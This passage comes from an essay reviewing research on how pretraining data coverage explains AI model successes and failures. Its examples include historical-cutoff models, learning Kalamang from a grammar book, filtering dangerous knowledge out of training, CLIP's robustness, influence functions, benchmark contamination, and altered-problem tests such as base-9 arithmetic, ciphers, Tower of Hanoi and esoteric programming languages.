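Part of what looks like missing ability in a historical model is unfamiliarity with modern wording. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They selected scenes on timeless topics such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting may have changed the difficulty a little, but that would not explain why the scores moved in opposite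 directions. Qwen3-4B still did better than TypewriterLM on the old-fashioned version, and slightly better than talkie, which scored 52.3%.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 866 questions about English-speaking societies between 1831 and 1930, so historical models have the advantage of being tested on their own period. It first compared the probabilities each model assigned to the right answer and to several wrong ones. On questions that required filling a gap in an old text, talkie rated the right answer most probable 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. So the twin had its own coverage gaps, in the language and facts of an earlier century.

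When the models had to write their own answers about the period, however, commercial models did much better than historical models trained only on text from that period. The commercial models train on a much larger and broader collection of text, including many old books, so the period is not new to them.

### Could an old model make a later discovery?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and his co-authors propose similar tests with later inventions and ideas, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They report no such discovery by talkie, and Luo and her co-authors report none by TypewriterLM.

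Both teams have measured something easier, a model's "surprise" at short descriptions of real events. Surprise is the number of bits per byte of text that the model would need to encode the description, and it is higher when the model assigns the words a lower probability. For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's surprise was also higher for events after its cutoff, while a modern model's stayed about the same across the centuries. These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could invent anything.

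For now, failure to discover relativity would not be informative, because these models are weak even at familiar subjects. On the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. A success would also be hard to trust unless someone had ruled out leaks. Levine and his co-authors announced plans for a larger model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. Failures by more capable models would be more informative, but a larger collection of text would also be harder to keep free of modern material.

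### A language from one grammar book

Some subjects are missing from ordinary pretraining because people have written very little about them. Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn to translate it from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short strings of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

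Early models could read only parts of the grammar book at a time. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take the whole book in its prompt, and the Gemini Team's paper *Gemini 1.5* reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. Many people took this as a striking case of a model learning a new language from its grammar.

However, the book contains both explanations of the grammar and more than 1,000 example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave these separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. They used a stricter score that also accounts for word order.

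| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with grammatical labels | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The model scored low without any material, which confirms that it knew almost no Kalamang. The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book but produced nearly all of the improvement. The explanations helped somewhat on their own but added very little once the model had the examples. With a selection of example sentences about 800 tokens long, the model scored 38.9 on translation into Kalamang, higher than it did with the whole book.

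Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences. It scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. Gemini's apparent ability to learn from a grammar could therefore be mostly ordinary learning from translated examples. They also criticized the original comparison with a person, because the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and the person might have learned from some of them while taking it. In the Gemini evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both the model's translations and their own.

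The model could make some use of grammatical information in another test, where it had to distinguish a real Kalamang sentence from a version with the words rearranged. A prompt that listed the language's grammatical features one by one, such as its usual word order, improved the model's score by up to 8% compared with a prompt containing the whole book. The list was about two thirds as long as the book. Perhaps the model could apply a grammatical rule when the prompt stated it explicitly, but had trouble extracting it from a discussion written for linguists.

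Gemini's ignorance of Kalamang was a coverage gap, and material in the prompt partly closed it. Its poor use of the explanations looks more like a reasoning gap, but the evidence for that is weaker. To establish a reasoning gap, someone would have to show that the explanations contained information that was missing from the examples and would have improved these translations. A fluent speaker who had also studied the book might be able to judge this, but Aycock and colleagues considered recruiting proficient speakers infeasible.

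The test is also weak evidence about whether a model can learn a language from nothing. Gemini had already been trained on English, many other languages and a great deal of translation, which is presumably why a thousand examples helped it so much. Researchers still use Kalamang for such tests, including in *SIEVE* (2026), but the grammar book is on the internet, so newer models may have seen it during pretraining. A good score from one of them would no longer show that it had learned the language from the prompt.

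### Removing dangerous knowledge

AI developers have a practical reason to leave a subject out of training data if knowledge of it could help someone cause great harm. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared those trained on the filtered text with those trained on unfiltered text.

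On multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the subject back to the filtered models, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining.

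This doesn't necessarily conflict with talkie nearly catching up with its twin in programming. The twin solved under 6% of the programming tasks, so talkie needed to solve only a few to come close.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example after a search tool had found it. Their failure without it is therefore an unusually clear example of a gap in what the training data covered.

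Removing a subject had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved most of the tasks, and its predecessor had scored only 33%.

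One likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out much more about hacking than about biological weapons from what remains in its training data. Kalai and Vempala distinguish between arbitrary and systematic facts. The properties of a particular microbe are largely arbitrary to the model, since general biology does not imply them and someone had to discover them by experiment. By contrast, many security flaws are programming mistakes, and a model that can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and find errors in it already has many of the skills that an attacker needs. Removing those skills as well would make the model a worse programmer, which Moonshot presumably did not want.

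If this explanation is right, Kimi's score is evidence against the reliability premise, because the model combined related skills to do something its training data no longer demonstrated directly. The jump from the predecessor's 33% fits this explanation. If the earlier model was trained on ordinary web text, including attack material, then general improvements raised the score far more than removing that material lowered it.

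There are other possible reasons, though. The biology questions mostly tested whether a model knew certain facts, while in hacking tests a model usually has a computer on which it can try something, see the result and try again. Trial and error can make up for missing knowledge in the hacking tests but not in the biology questions. Kimi is also far more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a stronger model may make better use of the same related knowledge.

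Moonshot's filter may also have been less thorough. Filters easily miss text, as Talkie's did with the New Deal, and hacking is harder to separate from ordinary text than the events of 1933 are. Network defense manuals and many software bug reports describe attacks. If a lot of this material stayed in the training data, Kimi's high score would be evidence that the data still covered hacking, not that the model could fill a gap.

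A better comparison would filter both subjects out of the same model's training data with equal care, then test factual knowledge and practical tasks in each subject. If related skills filled the gap in hacking, the filtered model should do badly on questions about the details of known attacks but still be good at finding a new flaw in code it has never seen. If the filter missed a lot of text, the model should do fairly well on both.

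## Searching training data for the source of an ability

When a model solves a problem that looks new, its training data may have contained something very similar. If the data are public, researchers can search them for such examples, and sometimes remove the examples and retrain the model. Much of this work began with CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned pictures, because it handled unusual pictures far better than earlier models.

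### Why CLIP recognizes sketches

CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Training moves the representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck" and chooses the closest.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why this works so well on unusual pictures. A model that is better at ordinary photographs usually also does better on unusual ones, so they compared models by their effective robustness:

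effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual pictures − accuracy predicted from the model's ImageNet score.

The prediction comes from models trained only on ImageNet. Most of these lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP loses about 6.

Fang and his co-authors considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the kinds of images, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the training method. Earlier studies had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP-style model trained on these captions was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with ordinary labels.

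They also trained an image network on about 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the pictures whose captions named one of them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and was about as robust as CLIP trained on all the captions, which scored 37.9%. Neither changing the phrases nor using similar training methods on ImageNet alone made a real difference, so the remaining explanation for the robustness was the kinds of images in the training data.

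Training on a broad collection of images could help a network recognize sketches by teaching it features that work in any style, or because the collection contains sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings in a standard sketch test, while the ImageNet training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%.

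To measure the effect of close matches between training images and test sketches, researchers found the ImageNet training image most similar to each sketch. They then removed every image that was even more similar to the sketch from a smaller version of LAION, deleting about 8.3 million of its 201 million images. When CLIP was trained on the remaining images, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score would reach about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

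A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed an entire style of image from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings and paintings. They then trained CLIP on different mixtures of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned sets of photographs and of renditions.

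| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them as models trained with them. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style.

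The two experiments support different conclusions because they removed different things. The earlier experiment left at least 11 million renditions in the training data. It removed sketches of dogs similar to those in the test, but the model could still learn from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. It mainly had to combine a familiar animal with a familiar style, whereas in the later experiment the style was new. The earlier result does not prove compositional generalization, though, because some less similar sketches of dogs may also have remained.

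The model did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Ten times the examples for each gain

The same question arises for individual objects. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests occurred in five collections of captioned images. Most concepts were objects, such as goldfish, but some were activities or places. An image–caption pair counted toward a concept's frequency only if one program found the word in the caption and an image-recognition program found the concept in the image. Captions alone would have been unreliable because the image and caption shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending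 on the collection.

They compared these frequencies with the performance of 34 models, ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, the relationship was roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples),

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose that a model recognizes 30% of the pictures of a concept with 100 training examples, and that b is 10 percentage points. It needs 1,000 examples to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The first gain of ten points takes 900 more examples, and the third takes 90,000 more. This is the "exponential data" of the title.

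More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The missing mass includes only what never occurs in the data, so it understates the problem if a model needs thousands of examples of each concept. Adding another web collection may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all web collections.

Udandarao and his co-authors then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, which suggests that they learn more from a few examples.

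The main objection is that rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. A tropical kingbird looks much like other kingbirds, whereas few things look like a pizza. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend after removing the 50 million images most similar to the tests, but this does not answer the objection. Their results with models trained on 30 million computer-generated images are more helpful, because frequency still predicted accuracy even though these images had a different mix of concepts. A direct test would be to retrain the model with more pictures of some rare concepts but not others.

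The title also uses "zero-shot" strictly, to mean recognizing a concept that was absent from pretraining. CLIP does classify zero-shot in the usual sense. The study therefore shows that CLIP relies heavily on how well pretraining covered individual concepts, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle only familiar pictures.

### Familiar objects in new combinations

Some of the same researchers tested how CLIP handles new combinations of familiar objects (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*). The model had to find the picture that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a picture. The objects in each selected example had all occurred in CLIP's pretraining data, but never all together in one example. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations when searching for pictures, and slightly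 worse when searching for captions.

They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which for two objects is

√(frequency of object 1 × frequency of object 2).

If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rare object raises the mean to about 31,600. The same increase would take nine million more pictures of the common object. Rare objects are therefore the bottleneck, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of simply collecting more data.

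As the controlled experiments suggested, rare parts are harder to recombine than common ones. But the test is fairly easy. A system could find a picture of a dog and a piano by looking for each separately, without understanding how they relate. A picture of five objects also counted as new if the five had never appeared together, even if four of them had. Wiedemer and colleagues note that results may be less predictable for scenes in which a model must match each of several objects with its own properties.

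### Common numbers and arithmetic

How often terms appear in training data has also strongly affected language models' accuracy, even on problems that follow a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. They counted the whole numbers in its public training data and asked it to multiply different numbers by every number from 1 to 50. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for 23, which was less common in the data.

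With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right on average. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the tenth of numbers most common in the training data than for the least common tenth. For addition, its average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap between those groups was 16.8 points. It converted decades to years almost perfectly whatever the number, perhaps because it only had to put a zero on the end.

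Even the rarer numbers in this study occurred millions of times, so the model had many chances to learn them. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had really learned to multiply would be about equally accurate for common and rare numbers. Part of the difference in accuracy may arise because common numbers include many round ones, such as 10 and 50, which are easier to multiply. A model may also combine a partly learned method with remembered results, like a child who knows some multiplication tables better than others.

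GPT-J-6B is now much weaker than the best models, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The underlying concern still applies, because a model's accuracy on the same rule can vary with how often the terms of a problem appear in its training data or, as in later tests with ciphers, with how probable the answer is as text.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) looked for signs of memorization in a wider range of tasks. It compared the probabilities that open models gave to answers with probabilities based on word sequences in their training data. One version of this measure, also used in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the data and counts which words follow it. If the model's ranking of words is similar to the ranking from these counts, the model may be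 reproducing patterns from its data. The study found no significant agreement of this kind for translation and school mathematics problems, and larger models produced more new phrase pairs when translating. Word-for-word recall is therefore a poor explanation for those tasks, but a model could still repeat an idea in different words.

### Documents that contain an answer or a method

Matching words cannot reveal whether a document actually affected an answer. The direct way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates what would happen instead. It uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on a text. In simplified form,

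influence = gradient for the answer × H⁻¹ × gradient for the document.

H describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Including H reduces the estimated effect in directions where changing the weights would sharply increase the error on the other training data. The influence is positive if learning from the document would make the answer more probable.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's responses to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations.

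For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the answers to reasoning questions were not simply missing from the documents.

The influential documents for reasoning often showed how to solve that type of problem. For the slope of a line through two points, the method is

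slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁),

so the line through (2, 3) and (5, 15) has a slope of 12/3 = 4. Documents containing this method, as code or mathematics, ranked among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. There was mostly no such overlap between factual questions.

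In Kalai and Vempala's terms, the year a library opened is an arbitrary fact and the slope of a line is a systematic one, so a text about the slope of one line can help a model find the slope of any other. If Ruis and her co-authors are right, a model can solve a problem far from any answer in its training data, provided the data demonstrate the method. The reliability premise then holds only if a problem counts as "near" the training data when the data demonstrate a method for solving it.

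The researchers searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so they could have missed the documents most important for reasoning. They consider this unlikely, partly because the high-ranking documents were so relevant and partly because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not show the same overlap. They also chose simple types of problem that the models usually solved, and they ignored the influence of later training. It is still unknown whether models rely on methods in the same way for harder problems.

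Influence functions can also be wrong. They assume that training has reached a point of lowest error, which large models rarely reach. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them by training small language models with and without sentences that contained a particular fact or type of grammar. The tests checked whether the models learned it from those sentences, and then whether influence functions ranked the same sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or grammar, and the results varied with the setting. Finding a method in the top-ranked documents is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the method mattered.

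Removing data provides more direct evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every example of phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned the construction from related constructions. But related examples are not always enough. When Oba and colleagues added invented words to training data, models learned grammar from sentences that showed it directly but failed to infer it from indirect evidence.

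### Test problems in other words

A few recent language models have fully public training data, which makes much larger searches possible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches to a model's output. But small changes can hide a source from the tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables. Each new name breaks an exact match into short fragments that many programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

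Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for matches in meaning instead. They examined 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model. A program selected the training examples most similar to each test problem, and another AI model judged whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the test problem. One test problem was to write a program that turns a nested list, such as [1, [2, 3]], into the plain list [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a program that did this in a different way.

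The researchers found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of problems in a test from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters missed nearly all of them. All the filters the researchers tried, combined, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in a logic test, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

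To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on those problems and on the other half. They saw no improvement on a related test of detective stories, and call this pattern *shallow generalization*. But Olmo scored close to chance on the detective stories before this training, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. For programming, they used a more suitable comparison test, and training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on it from 55.3% to 67.0%.

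In a more realistic experiment, they added four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR problems to a set of 10,000 training examples, which matched their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 problems than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo, part of the difference was because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

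These gains support Chollet's concern that practice on similar problems can inflate a score. But the definition of a semantic duplicate includes more general problems with the same solution, so some of the documents that Ruis and colleagues regard as teaching a method might count as contamination here. Finding such documents cannot show whether a model learned a narrow trick or a useful skill, because that depends on how well it applies what it learned to different problems.

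### The limits of searching

If a related document is in the training data, the model could have learned the answer from it, but this doesn't show that the model copied the answer. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), tracing a piece of a model's knowledge to its source in the pretraining data is still an open research problem. A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive, since the source may be in another language or in a part of the data that nobody searched.

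Outside researchers cannot search the training data of most frontier models, because the companies keep it secret. Olmo's results may not apply to these models. Their training sets are probably larger and may include many deliberately reworded problems, so they could contain more duplicates. The models are also more capable and may learn more general methods from the same examples. To find out how these models handle something new, outsiders have to change familiar problems or invent new ones.

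## Tests that alter familiar problems

An outsider can test a closed model by taking a problem it solves and changing one thing. If the change is irrelevant, such as a different name or number, a model that has learned the method should score as well as before. If the change reverses a rule, a model that relies on familiar patterns will give the old answer.

### Base 9, ciphers and small kiwis

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested such reversals in *Reasoning or Reciting?* In one task, models had to add numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and so does 2 + 6 + 1. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was almost always right in base 10 but much less often in base 9. It was also worse at judging whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting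 squares.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 understood the changes, for example by asking where each chess piece now started. It mostly did, so its failures look like gaps in reasoning. It still scored above chance on many of the altered tasks, so it was not merely reciting memorized answers.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) kept the rule the same and varied how common the task or the answer was. GPT-4 was far better at decoding messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher popular online, than messages with a shift of two places, which is rare. Even with the popular cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

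Probability should not matter here, because each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. It matters if a model is slightly unsure of the letters and lets its expectations about English fill in the rest. In simplified form,

support for an answer = fit with the coded letters × probability as text.

If the right answer fits the letters ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more probable as text, the wrong answer comes out ten times more likely. This effect was smaller but still present in reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before answering. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 later in 2024, its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

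In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered school mathematics problems. Changing only the names and numbers lowered most models' scores, though GPT-4o's hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, but several models subtracted the five smaller ones. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview, the most robust model tested.

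School problems rarely contain numbers the solution doesn't need, so the habit of using every number works on almost all of them, much as writing a final 0 worked on every training example for Marcus's copying network.

### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, another group at Apple, again including Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which changed only the size of a problem. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as more pieces are added. The models, from early 2025, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. The table covers three of the puzzles.

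| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where the models began to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers that can only slide or jump forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |

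The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, both scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model's score collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of its 64,000-token allowance left.

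In the most informative experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Its performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. The same happened with Checker Jumping, whose solution a model is less likely to have memorized.

Marcus read the results as support for his training-distribution argument. In his reading, the models coped with puzzle sizes like those in their training and broke down beyond them. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. They suggested a similar explanation, that larger River Crossing puzzles might be scarce on the web.

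Neither they nor Marcus counted examples in any training data, so this is an explanation after the fact. It fits River Crossing poorly, because the classic version, about three jealous husbands and their wives, also has three pairs and has been in print for centuries. Replacing the couples with actors and agents doesn't change the logic. Missing knowledge of the method cannot explain the Tower of Hanoi result either, since Marcus notes that programs for solving it are freely available online, and the prompt supplied the algorithm. A correct list of 255 moves might be rare in training data, which would make the puzzle new in length and the failure a reasoning gap.

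### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days from Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest objection is that the original test included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked every answer to them wrong. The objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version. However, it does not explain why most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

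Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi needs about

10 × (2^n − 1)

tokens. That is 41,000 for 12 disks but 82,000 for 13, more than the allowance. The objection holds for 13 disks and above, which the revised version leaves out. It fails at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He therefore suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some answers may have failed for that reason. But according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first mistake in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40 of 255, and a model that merely stops early makes no wrong move.

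A further objection is that long answers magnify small errors. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets m moves right with probability p^m. For p = 0.99, the chance of a fully correct answer is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. A steady error rate of 1% would therefore look like a collapse on a graph, even though the model's reasoning had not changed.

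Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This is inconclusive, because a model that always chooses its most probable word can still choose a wrong one. Their other figures are better evidence. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it nearly always solved it, so the error rate per move apparently rose with the size of the puzzle. A small, steady error rate also cannot explain failure on an 11-move River Crossing.

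However, the exact point of collapse means less than the word "collapse" suggests. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 4 blocks without randomness but not until 30 blocks with it. The puzzle's prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding a valid one, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.

Finally, Lawsen objected that the test banned the sensible way to solve the puzzle, which was to write a program. When he asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little understanding.

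A model that can write and run a program has no practical difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi, so the collapse is weak evidence of what such a system can do at work. But a correct program also shows that the model knew the method, which strengthens the case that its failure to carry out the moves was a reasoning gap. People have the same gap, and Marcus conceded that many go wrong with eight disks. He added that they usually do so for lack of memory, which he does not accept as an excuse for a computer.

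These models were from early 2025, and their collapse points are out of date. Readers commenting on Marcus's essay soon reported correct solutions for eight and nine disks, one of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nobody established whether those systems had run a program to find them.

### Ordinary programs in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) kept the problems and changed the programming language used to solve them. It used 80 short tasks and five languages invented as jokes or challenges. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. In Shakespeare, a program is a play whose characters calculate by insulting and flattering one another. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells.

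One of the easiest tasks is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, which takes one line of Python. A leading model's first attempt in Brainfuck was

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The commas read one character into each of two neighbouring cells. The loop in square brackets takes 1 from the right cell and adds 1 to the left cell until the right one is empty, and the full stop prints the result. The addition works, but a computer stores the character "5" as a code number, so the program adds codes instead of the numbers they stand for and prints a stray symbol where "12" should be. A correct program has to convert the characters to numbers, handle minus signs and more than one digit, and convert the result back.

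The best of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 tasks in Python and in JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, and no model solved any task above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

The prompt contained full documentation for the language, so the models had its rules. One of the researchers had used the same documentation to write correct solutions to most of the tasks, checking them with an interpreter (a program that runs the code). Three worked examples raised the models' average score by only 0.8 points. Letting the models correct their code using feedback from the interpreter, for up to five rounds, helped a little more and produced the 11.2%.

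Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop to unfamiliarity. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they found 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. But the rarer languages are also hard by design, as they acknowledge, so the comparison with Python does not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Even a fluent Brainfuck programmer would take much longer on these tasks than in Python. A cleaner test would use an invented language that is as convenient as Python but looks different. An earlier study they cite came closer by using Pyth, a compressed relative of Python. Worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

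The models' errors differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, every program by every model was invalid, usually because it contained visible characters, even when the prompt forbade them.

### What changed with a workspace

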